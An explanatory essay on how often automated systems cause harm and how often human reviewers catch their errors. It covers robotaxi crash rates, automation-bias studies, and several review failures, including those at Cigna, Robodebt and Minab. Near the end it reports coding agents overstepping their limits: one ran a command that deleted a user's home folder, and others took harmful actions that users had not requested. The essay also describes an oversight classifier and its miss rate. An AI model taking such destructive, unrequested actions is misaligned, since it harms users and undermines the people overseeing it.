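Waymo voluntarily reports driving 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts crashes from its mandatory reports to NHTSA, regardless of fault, and compares their rate with an estimated rate for human drivers in the same areas.

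| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in the vehicle itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% fewer |

The top row implies about three crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers at the benchmark rate. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap, even with so small a count. The 95% confidence interval reaches about nine crashes, which would still be 85% fewer. Waymo needs a police report to put a crash in this row and marks the case as unknown if it can't get one. If it had missed three more crashes this way, the reduction would still be about 90%.

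Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used methods from peer-reviewed papers that its staff wrote, and outsiders can download the data and repeat the calculation.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

To compare its cars with human drivers, Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates for the areas where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars mostly use, which excludes freeways. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, which makes the comparison fair because Waymo's own crashes are also counted per vehicle. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. Nationally in 2022, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so using the lower figure would make Waymo look worse than it is.

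The next adjustment is for location. The human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Rates also vary within a city, so Waymo gives more weight to human crash rates in the districts where its cars drive most.

Waymo raises the injury benchmark to account for crashes that people don't report to police, which NHTSA estimates are 32% of injury crashes nationally. That rate may not hold in these cities. If Waymo made the adjustment by dividing the police figure by 0.68, the benchmark without it would be about 2.56, and the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust the benchmarks for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so they may be somewhat too low, which would understate its advantage.

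### What the comparison leaves out

The benchmark covers all drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or in old cars, so it shows how Waymo compares with current traffic but not with a sober, attentive driver. Waymo says it can't build a benchmark for attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The effect of old cars is easier to estimate. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million Waymo miles and found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent models.

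Waymo publishes no separate death rate because it hasn't driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison with human drivers. Its comparison also leaves out crashes in which its car touched nothing. For example, it excludes a crash in which a Waymo stops suddenly and two cars behind it collide with each other, though NHTSA may receive a report. Waymo excludes these crashes because police data do not count untouched vehicles either. This keeps the two sets of data consistent, but it could hide a harm that driverless cars cause more often than people do. The human benchmark also ignores the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

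Waymo cars sometimes travel empty, which leaves fewer people to hurt, but this probably explains little of the reduction in injuries. Waymo says that its count includes everyone in the crash, and that airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car. The reduction in airbag deployments is about the same as the reduction in injuries.

The figures combine all software versions, and an average can hide a fault that affects every car at once. In 2025 Waymo recalled more than 1,200 driverless cars over software that had caused crashes, according to CBS News (*Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*).

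### Tesla's supervised system

Tesla comes closest to running one family of software in both modes. Owners supervise Full Self-Driving at Level 2, and Tesla's robotaxis use a modified version, some with nobody in the driver's seat.

Tesla reports that cars under the supervised system have fewer major collisions per mile than Teslas that people drive manually with active safety features, with reductions ranging from 40% on local streets to 69% on main urban roads. Tesla considers this its most direct comparison because the cars and the data collection are the same, but acknowledges that the comparison does not control for weather, traffic, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. If owners turn the system off in heavy rain, for example, the manual miles include the worst conditions and the comparison overstates the software's safety.

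The reduction is also a joint result of the software and the driver. Tesla itself argues that the system shouldn't be judged only on how well it carries out manoeuvres, because its safety also depends on driver monitoring and on the driver's ability to take over. That is a fair defence of a Level 2 product, but it means we can't tell from the supervised record how safe the same software would be alone.

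Tesla reported 135 Level 2 crashes to NHTSA in March 2026, 209 in June and a record 236 in July (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla's record month*). At July's pace, it would file about 2,800 reports a year, roughly three-quarters of what NHTSA expects from all Level 2 makers, presumably in part because Tesla's cars transmit more data than most.

Four of the July crashes killed a total of seven people. In one, in Maryland, a Tesla turned left across the path of a motorcycle, killing both people on it and a passenger in the car. Tesla's data confirmed that the system was engaged in all four, but the company redacted the description of each crash, the software version and whether the road was one the system was designed for. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether the software failed, the driver overrode it, or neither could have avoided the crash. Lambert, who writes for the electric-vehicle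 site Electrek, had to match the reports to police and news accounts to identify the crashes. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a later death with the same problem.

The NTSB also investigated the two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. NHTSA says that Level 2 crash reports have informed numerous investigations of its own.

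Companies must report airbag deployments at both levels, which allows a rough comparison. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 414 Level 2 Tesla crashes with airbag deployments off the highway between January and September 2026. That is up 186% from a year earlier, which implies about 145 in the same months of 2025. Tesla reports just over 700 million non-highway miles in North America in 2025, or perhaps 525 million in nine months, so its 2025 rate was about 0.28 such crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate is 0.29.

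The match between Tesla's and Waymo's crash rates is probably a coincidence. Waymo drives in dense cities, while Tesla owners drive everywhere and choose when to use the system. Tesla's crash count also includes crashes on its older Autopilot, but its total miles leave out Autopilot driving. Still, the match suggests that a supervised car and a driverless one can have similar crash rates, even though only the supervised car has a person to catch errors.

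Tesla's airbag crashes, including those on highways, rose from about 350 to 950, so its miles would have had to grow by a factor of 2.7 for the crash rate to stay level. Motorhead argues that the miles grew more slowly, and that Tesla's own safety reports also show fewer miles between collisions.

### Tesla's robotaxis before and after the monitors

Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car to monitor it. By February 2026 the cars had been in 14 crashes over about 800,000 paid miles, or one per 57,000 miles. Grzelewski (2026), in *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole*, puts this at nearly four times the human rate.

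That ratio is probably too high, because robotaxi reports include scrapes that people don't report. If 78% of the 14 crashes were too mild for a police report, as in the IIHS study, about three would remain. That is 3.9 per million miles, close to the national rate of 3.3 for human-driven vehicles. This correction is crude, because the IIHS percentage also covers other companies' vehicles. Even so, a rate near the human average would be a weak result for cars with a monitor aboard to prevent crashes.

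Tesla had redacted its descriptions of robotaxi crashes, but they became public in May 2026. EVwire, a trade newsletter, found mostly curb scrapes, clipped mirrors and stationary Teslas that other drivers had hit. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* noted that two crashes happened while a remote employee was driving the car. Even minor crashes can reveal that remote driving is a weak fallback.

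Tesla began removing the monitors on January 22, 2026, though some of its Model Y robotaxis still had them in October, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Aiming Sell Cybercab Robotaxis by End of Year Despite Federal Probe* (2026). Motorhead counts 43 robotaxi crashes through September, 19 with monitors and 24 without. The driverless cars had covered nearly 2 million miles by then, so they crashed about once every 83,000 miles. That is less often than the monitored cars crashed up to February. But the lower rate doesn't show that removing the monitors helped, because the software, the roads and perhaps the mix of minor crashes had also changed.

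Driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. Motorhead calls this a surge and says that crashes grew faster than miles, but Tesla's mileage figures don't support that. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports that Tesla gave a figure of more than 380,000 miles on its July earnings call. If that figure ran to the end of June, there had been six crashes by then, or one per 63,000 miles. There were 18 more over the next 1.6 million miles, or one per 90,000. These numbers are too small to prove that the rate improved.

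Tesla's claim of no notable incidents isn't strong evidence. The claim doesn't define "notable", and several crashes were already on record. At the human crash rate in Waymo's Austin benchmark, an average driver would have about a 94% chance of driving 380,000 miles without a serious-injury crash.

By September at least one driverless Tesla crash had sent someone to hospital. In 2 million miles, human drivers would have six or seven injury crashes at the Austin benchmark rate, and Waymo would have one at its rate there. If the hospital case was the only injury crash, Tesla is doing well so far. Serious injuries are too rare to judge, since average human drivers would probably have none over that distance.

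The remote driving is more worrying. Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote employee was steering, three of them since the monitors began to leave. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. A Level 4 car is supposed to reach a safe stop without a person, and these cars may have done so, but a remote employee working through cameras then had to move them and hit something. Motorhead found no such case in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company.

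Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, notes that every remote takeover in the reports ended in a collision. This would be true of any set of crash reports, because they leave out takeovers that went well. Estimating the risk of remote driving would require the total number of takeovers.

Tesla's newest robotaxi, the Cybercab, began carrying paying passengers in September in cars without a steering wheel or pedals, according to Loynds. Four of its eight reported crashes involved driverless cars, and the other four involved versions with controls and a human supervisor. Most happened at low speed, but a supervised car crashed at 53 mph in Florida, and the report lists the injuries as unknown. NHTSA is investigating how Tesla decided that a car without manual controls meets federal safety standards. The fleet is too new and too small to give a useful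 crash rate.

### Why the most autonomous cars can have the better record

Waymo's driverless cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, even though nobody aboard can catch an error. Removing the person should increase harm if nothing else changes, but in the harm formula a low enough error rate can outweigh a high propagation probability. Waymo worked on the error rate first. Its operators supervised 6.1 million miles in 2019 alone, before nearly all of its driverless driving. Its record comes from surface streets in cities with little snow.

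If its robotaxi service kept growing at the same pace, Tesla had logged at most about a million paid robotaxi miles when it removed its monitors, although customers had by then supervised its driving software for billions of miles. Its driverless cars in Austin used to stop at 11 p.m., but Tesla quickly relaxed that limit and now offers rides around the clock in every city it serves.

Waymo's results compare its cars with ordinary drivers, not with the same cars under supervision, so they don't show that removing the operators had no effect on safety. About 88 of its roughly 180 injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, the type its operators could rarely prevent in 2019. If operators could still prevent 80% of the others, as they did with other kinds of contact in 2019, injury crashes would fall to a little over 100. That estimate is probably too optimistic, since the software has improved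 and may already avoid the crashes that were easy to prevent. Supervision could still make an already safe fleet safer, but it would require a trained person in every car.

The record also may not carry over when a company expands where its cars drive. Waymo has started driving on freeways but has too few miles there for a statistical comparison, so the 82% figure provides little evidence about errors at 65 mph.

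## When human approval checks nothing

A loan officer who approves whatever the software recommends makes the same loans the software would make alone. The bank can say that the software only advises, because a person signs every decision, but the software's errors still reach customers. A Level 2 car, which relies on its driver to catch its errors, has much the same problem when the driver stops watching the road.

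### The catch rate

What matters for harm is the *catch rate*, the share of the system's wrong outputs that the reviewer stops. Srivastava and Sah equate the propagation probability with the chance that a faulty output goes through. If a reviewer catches a share $c$ of the errors, that chance is $1-c$. Since some errors that go through are harmless, the formula also needs $h$, the share of them that do harm:

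$$q = (1-c)\,h.$$

With no reviewer, or with one who approves everything, $c$ is zero and $q$ equals $h$. The bank in the credit example made 30 errors a month. A reviewer with a catch rate of 85% would let 4 or 5 through, and one with a rate of 20% would let 24 through.

*Rubber-stamping* means approving an output without a check that could have caught an error in it. A reviewer who doesn't look at the output is rubber-stamping, and so is one who examines it carefully but has only the information the software had. For example, a wrong income figure that was plausible enough for the software to accept will also look plausible to the reviewer.

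### Why reviewers let errors through

People tend to favor an automated suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it, which researchers call *automation bias*. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that audit code, draws on this research to distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the system did not flag. Approving a command that deletes the wrong database is an error of commission. If the tool requires approval only for payments and the user never checks deletions, losing the database is an error of omission, and reading the approval prompts more carefully would not have prevented it.

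The bias may not be limited to advice from machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment in which people wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made readers less accurate whichever label it carried.

Reviewers probably catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. If one request in 1,000 is wrong and a person handles 100 a day, a wrong one comes up about once every two working weeks, and every careful check in between ends in approval. Wang and colleagues cite research in which people who were there to check automated recommendations came to accept them without scrutiny, and evidence that people become less ready to step in as a system gets more reliable. A more accurate model can therefore lower the share of errors that reviewers catch. If a new version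 makes half as many errors but that share falls from 80% to 50%, 25% more errors get through.

Reviewers also need enough information and enough time to use it. According to *Trusting the Tool*, AI explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the task alone, but can increase it in other cases.

The evidence on time pressure is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%, then saw an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, wrong AI advice led them to drop a correct judgement. This rate was about the same with and without time pressure, but the estimates were further from the truth when time was short. The 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right, so the 7% isn't the rate at which experts missed the AI's errors.

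The effect of blame is harder to measure. An officer who wrongly overrules the software has made the mistake alone, while one who wrongly follows it can point to the software and the employer who bought it. That gives people a reason to agree even when they have doubts. Laboratory experiments probably understate this effect, since volunteers risk little by disagreeing with the machine.

### Experiments with wrong advice

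The best-known measurement comes from radiology. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 study by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a standard category that guides what happens to the patient next. For each mammogram, they saw a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave them reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 suggestions wrong.

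According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the AI's suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones. The three groups had 11, 11 and 5 members, so the average radiologist was right in only about 27% of the cases with wrong advice.

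If the catch rate were 27% in practice, the system would be close to acting alone, but the true rate may well be higher or lower. The readers did not rate the mammograms without a suggestion, so some of their mistakes may have had nothing to do with the advice. The 27% figure also excludes cases where a radiologist rejected the suggested category but picked another wrong one, although the AI's error was stopped. The system was simulated, as the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, so the study measures how readers respond to what they take for an AI. The suggestions were wrong 30% of the time, which a hospital would presumably not tolerate for long. Rarer errors might be harder to spot, which would lower the catch rate.

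Training doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned half of the doctors to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%.

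These averages understate the effect, because half of the cases in the misled group had no planted error. If the misled doctors did as well on those as the other group did, they put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the cases with planted errors, which is far better than the radiologists did. But the doctors didn't have to consult the advice, and only about 70% of them did, according to NEJM Clinician.

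A more recent study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), involved errors the AI made itself. In it, 46 doctors each answered 16 exam questions on skin disease. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and kept or changed their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

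The study's counts also make it possible to work out roughly what happened when the AI was wrong:

| | Doctor's final answer right | Doctor's final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (about 644 answers) | 577 | 67 |
| AI wrong (about 92 answers) | 31 | 61 |

The doctors were a poor check on the AI. They ended with the right answer in about a third of the cases where the AI was wrong, and they turned about 67 of its right answers into wrong ones. The AI alone would have been right about 87.5% of the time, five percentage points more often than the doctors who had its help. A 2026 trial cited in *AI Consilium* (2026) had a similar result. Doctors working with an AI beat doctors with conventional resources but did not clearly beat the AI alone.

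These results don't mean hospitals should remove the doctor. The study used exam questions with a single best answer, whereas a doctor in a clinic can examine the patient and ask about things the question leaves out. The table also supports using the AI if the alternative is a doctor working without it. But an organisation that justifies a risky system by saying a doctor checks it needs the figures in the lower row, which overall accuracy hides.

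Citations seem to have weakened the doctors' check on the AI. In 48 of the 92 cases, the doctor had been right before seeing the AI's wrong answer. Of these, doctors kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, so part of this difference may arise because doctors already drawn to the AI's answer read its sources more generously.

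### Where reviewers do catch errors

The 23 out of 25 figure is also evidence that review can work. All of those doctors committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, and *Trusting the Tool* reports that deciding first reduces over-reliance. They rarely changed their answers when the sources gave them no reason to.

Expertise also helps. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on brain scans with and without an AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers marked 63% of readings as unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers marked 63% as unremarkable both times. Each group made only 30 such readings, so the study could have missed a modest effect on the experts. The very experienced radiologists in the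 mammography study followed wrong suggestions, so experience alone doesn't guarantee that a reader will catch the AI's errors.

Waymo's operators are the clearest success outside medicine, having prevented about 80% of the simulated contacts that were not rear-end collisions. They could see the road for themselves, and a wrong takeover had almost no consequences for them. Disagreeing is much harder for a reviewer who must request a file, spend ten minutes reading it and then explain the delay to a manager.

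### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023 the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported on how the US health insurer Cigna refused certain claims. A computer compared the patient's diagnosis with a list of conditions for which Cigna considered the test or treatment necessary. If the diagnosis wasn't on the list, the claim went to a company doctor, who signed the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

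A doctor can't check a diagnosis in 1.2 seconds, and former employees said the doctors did not see the patient's records. One refusal concerned a $350 vitamin D test that had confirmed a deficiency in a Maryland man. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal on appeal, and only an outside reviewer who read the medical record overturned it, seven months after the test. This is one case, but it illustrates how a reviewer with the right information can catch an error that a doctor had signed off on.

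Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal such a refusal. Unless people whose claims were wrongly refused appeal much more often than others, appeals can catch only about one error in twenty.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and said it was "incorrect" that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a later statement, Cigna said that the process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it automatically pays 94% of the claims involved, and that medical directors review the ones whose codes don't match. It also said that the review takes place after treatment, so nobody is denied care, and that the software matches codes without using AI. The last point seems right, and the case is about automation more broadly. But the 94% figure doesn't answer the criticism, which concerns the claims that the software did not pay. ProPublica didn't establish how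 many of the 300,000 refusals were wrong. If the list of conditions was accurate, most of them may have been correct under Cigna's policy, even though no one was checking.

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California. The insurance terms at issue leave decisions on medical necessity to a medical director. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the court held that Cigna could not read those terms as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The court had to take the patients' allegations as true at that stage, so it did not find that Cigna had done this. It also accepted Cigna's evidence that three of the patients' claims had never gone through the process. Cigna (2025) denied that the process is an "algorithm" and that its decisions broke the law. In August 2026 the two sides were still taking testimony,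 and their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) set out a schedule running into 2027.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, left most of the checking to the people it accused. The government compared its welfare records with yearly income figures from the tax office, spreading each person's income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other six, would have been treated as earning A$1,000 a fortnight all year, including the months with no income, and billed for a debt they did not owe. Previously, staff had looked into such mismatches before the government demanded money. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the figure, often with payslips that were years old.

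Australia's Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. The calculation was simple and used no AI. One wrong assumption did so much damage because the government applied it to hundreds of thousands of people with hardly any human involvement.

The government conceded in 2019 that a debt based on averaging alone was unlawful. It later repaid the money but settled the main lawsuit without admitting liability. Scott Morrison, the social services minister when the scheme began, apologised as prime minister in 2020 for the hardship it had caused. In 2023 he rejected a royal commission's findings against him.

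### The SCHUFA ruling

European law limits decisions that a machine makes alone, so it matters legally whether a person who follows a score has decided anything. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay a loan. A bank refused a loan to a woman with a poor score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and treated the details as secret, according to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*. SCHUFA also argued that it only informed the banks and that they made the decisions.

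In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the European Union's highest court rejected that view. It held that a score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. The court relied on the German judges' account that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases", as Verfassungsblog (2023) explains. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If the score were mere preparation, the rules on automated decisions would not bind the agency, and the bank would presumably not know how the agency had produced the number. The case then went back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption permits such scoring, according to the law firm Michalsons.

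The ruling treats a person's routine agreement as no decision at all, much as the California court did with the button. But the legal test depends on who made the decision, while the harm formula depends on how many errors got through, so the test doesn't measure the catch rate. A bank that follows a very accurate score in almost all cases may be right to do so, while one that overrules the score half the time may be overruling it in the wrong cases.

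### The strike on a school in Minab

Military targeting raises the same problem at far higher stakes, and the most prominent case is still in dispute. During the war the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, had helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), press reports citing US officials attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had released no findings by late November.

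Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The system reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported.

We can't tell from a human's final decision whether anyone could have caught the error. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but 100 officers working in parallel could have spent more than two hours on each. Officers who checked the target against the same outdated information would have confirmed it however long they took. Without the Pentagon's findings, the public can't tell which of these happened, or whether an AI error was involved.

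### What the 93% figure means

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code accept 93% of its permission requests, and warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The acceptance rate alone doesn't show that users approve requests without checking them. If 95% of the requests are harmless, a reviewer who refuses only the harmful ones will accept 95%, which is more than the users did.

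Suppose that 50 requests in every 1,000 are harmful. All four reviewers below accept exactly 93%:

| Reviewer | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every harmful request | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| Catches half of them | 25 | 45 | 25 |
| Refuses at random | 3 or 4 | 66 or 67 | 46 or 47 |
| Catches none | 0 | 70 | 50 |

If one request in twenty is harmful, developers could catch every harmful request or none and still accept 93% of all requests. A refusal doesn't prove vigilance either, since a developer may refuse a safe command because another approach would be tidier. If harmful requests are much rarer, the acceptance rate is even less informative. With one harmful request in 1,000, catching it rather than missing it changes the acceptance rate by only a tenth of a percentage point.

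Measuring the catch rate, the share of harmful requests that users refuse, requires knowing which requests were harmful. Experts could label a large sample of past requests without seeing what the users decided, and then count how many of the harmful ones were refused. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, they would need to label about 100,000 to find 100, and an estimated catch rate of 50% would still be uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Planting harmful requests in a test environment would take less work, but planting them too often would keep people more alert than they are in real work. Approval times are easier to record. An approval faster than anyone could read the command would show that nobody checked it, but a slow one may only mean that the user was away from the screen.

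Anthropic has done this kind of measurement for the classifier that replaces the user in auto mode. The classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff and missed 17% of 52 actions in which the agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, but it does not say how many came from each group. Those numbers would give a first estimate of how often its own staff catch such actions, though the estimate would be too high because it leaves out errors that nobody noticed.

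Users who approve actions by hand may catch very roughly 55% of the harmful actions that an agent attempts without being asked. In Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with human approval contained a harmful action that the user had not asked for, against 2.4% in auto mode. If the agents attempted such actions equally often in both, and the classifier missed 17% of them, the users missed about 45%. That would be much better than rubber-stamping but well below the classifier's catch rate of 83%. This estimate has all the weaknesses of that comparison, and users who read each command closely may do much better. Anthropic says that replacing careful manual approval with the classifier is "arguably a regression".

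## Coding tools: from insecure suggestions to destructive commands

In 2021, GitHub's Copilot could suggest the next lines of a program, and the programmer decided whether to keep them. Five years later, coding tools write whole programs and run commands on the computers that hold them. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, cite a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers in which 68% used coding agents at work every day. They also cite Google's statement that agents generate 75% of its new code, and say developers review agent-generated code less and less.

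### How often AI-written code is insecure

Pearce and colleagues (2021) had Copilot complete programs in situations where a careless programmer would leave a security hole. About 40% of the results were vulnerable, according to *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026). A suggestion does no harm until somebody uses it, so Perry and colleagues (2022) tested people instead of the tool and found that participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one.

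Later measurements vary widely. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a test in which 45% of AI-written samples failed security checks. It also cites a study by Schreiber and Tippe of 7,703 GitHub files attributed to AI tools. That study found detectable weaknesses in 12.1%, but it is unclear whether that share covers all the files or only the Python files.

Wu and colleagues gave six agents 450 tasks built from 150 real security holes. Each task described what the software should do without mentioning security. Hidden tests checked whether the program worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it. The agents produced working programs in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but programs that both worked and resisted the attack in only 16.4% to 25.1%. On a separate set of 105 tasks in C and C++, the best combination of agent and model reached 23.8%, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security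 Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026).

These results look far worse than Copilot's in 2021, but Wu and colleagues deliberately favored difficult cases, in which the original repair had changed many files and lines. Pearce and colleagues also chose risky situations, while the GitHub study examined files without selecting for risk. The gap between 12% and 75% therefore reflects the choice of tasks more than progress or decline. Evidence is also mixed on whether newer models write more secure code. The test with the 45% failure rate found no improvement in newer and larger models, while Sun and colleagues say that newer generations write fewer vulnerabilities.

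The error rate also depends on the instructions. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, the share of tasks in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a working and secure program rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, and the share of its working programs that were vulnerable fell from 72% to 47%. The same sentence raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's share of tasks with a working and secure program by only about one percentage point.

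Flaws in existing code can also make an agent's new code less secure. Sun and colleagues gave agents the same task in two versions of a real project, one with a flaw in similar code elsewhere and one with that code repaired. Across 20 such pairs, agents wrote secure code an average of 35.4 percentage points less often in the flawed version. In a more artificial test, where the neighboring code belonged to unrelated applications that the agent did not need to read, flawed neighbors lowered the success rate by only about 3.4 points. The effect in ordinary work probably depends on how closely the new code resembles the old.

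When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents found the flaw 69.9% of the time. A review by the same model could therefore stop many of these errors before release. The figure covers only vulnerable code, though, so it doesn't measure how often the agents raise false alarms.

### How a flaw becomes a breach

An insecure piece of code has to pass several people and checks before it hurts anyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer accepts a flawed suggestion half the time. A reviewer misses the flaw 60% of the time and the tests miss it 90% of the time. The team releases the code 80% of the time, and an attacker finds and exploits the flaw in 5% of released code. The chance that the flaw leads to a breach is

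$$0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.05 \approx 1.1\%.$$

If an agent adds the code to the project by itself and nobody reviews it, the first two steps disappear and the chance that each flaw causes a breach more than triples, to 3.6%.

Tests miss many security flaws because most of them check whether software works. In one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, the model Kimi K3 rebuilt a feature for importing archives of files. It wrote 33 checks, fixed a bug they exposed, and passed all 14 hidden tests of whether the feature worked. It failed all four security tests because it read the uploaded text with a function that lets the text choose which objects the program creates. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 used a safe version of that function and passed the security tests.

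Months may pass between release and attack, which leaves time for a security scan or a later rewrite to remove the flaw. But if agents copy nearby code during that time, as in Sun and colleagues' experiments, one flaw can become several before anybody looks. A breach can also be harder to repair than a deletion, since a backup can restore deleted data but cannot make leaked data secret again.

Lovable, a service whose agent builds apps from plain-language descriptions, falls between the slow path and the fast one. Wang and colleagues report that its agent wrote an access check that let in the people it should have blocked, and that nobody noticed before it had shipped in more than 170 apps. Their short entry cites two sources for this, so the faulty check and the count of apps may come from separate events.

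Here the agent did more than suggest code, because the code went into working apps without a reviewer who understood it. Harm still required a stranger to visit an affected app and reach data that the check should have protected, and Wang and colleagues don't say how many did. Until then, the owner could have easily repaired the check. The number of apps also matters, because anyone who learns of such a flaw in one app can try it on the others. Cruise could correct 950 driverless cars with one software update, but each of these apps presumably had its own copy of the code.

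### Generated, run, done

A destructive command has far fewer steps to pass. In a case described by the software company Docker, a developer asked Claude for routine cleanup, and it ran

`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The first three names are project folders. The last is the user's entire home folder, and `rm -rf` deletes whatever it is given without asking for confirmation. Within seconds, the developer had lost documents, family photos and years of project files. A check before the command runs can prevent such a loss, and a backup can limit it, but a colleague has no chance to notice the mistake in between.

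Under the invented numbers above, about one flaw in 93 leads to a breach. If a destructive command always does harm once it runs, an agent that ran one for every 93 flaws it wrote would cause harm as often through the commands as through the flaws. A model's destructive commands can therefore matter a great deal even if they are rare, and a test of how often its code is insecure reveals little about them.

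Having a person run AI-written code doesn't always prevent harm. Gizmochina (2026) reported that a cleanup script written by OpenAI's Codex emptied a developer's F: drive, including project files, because of one misused backslash. The user had asked for a script, and it is unclear whether the user or the agent ran it. If the user did, the AI had only given advice, and the files were still lost. Few people would have spotted the error by reading the script.

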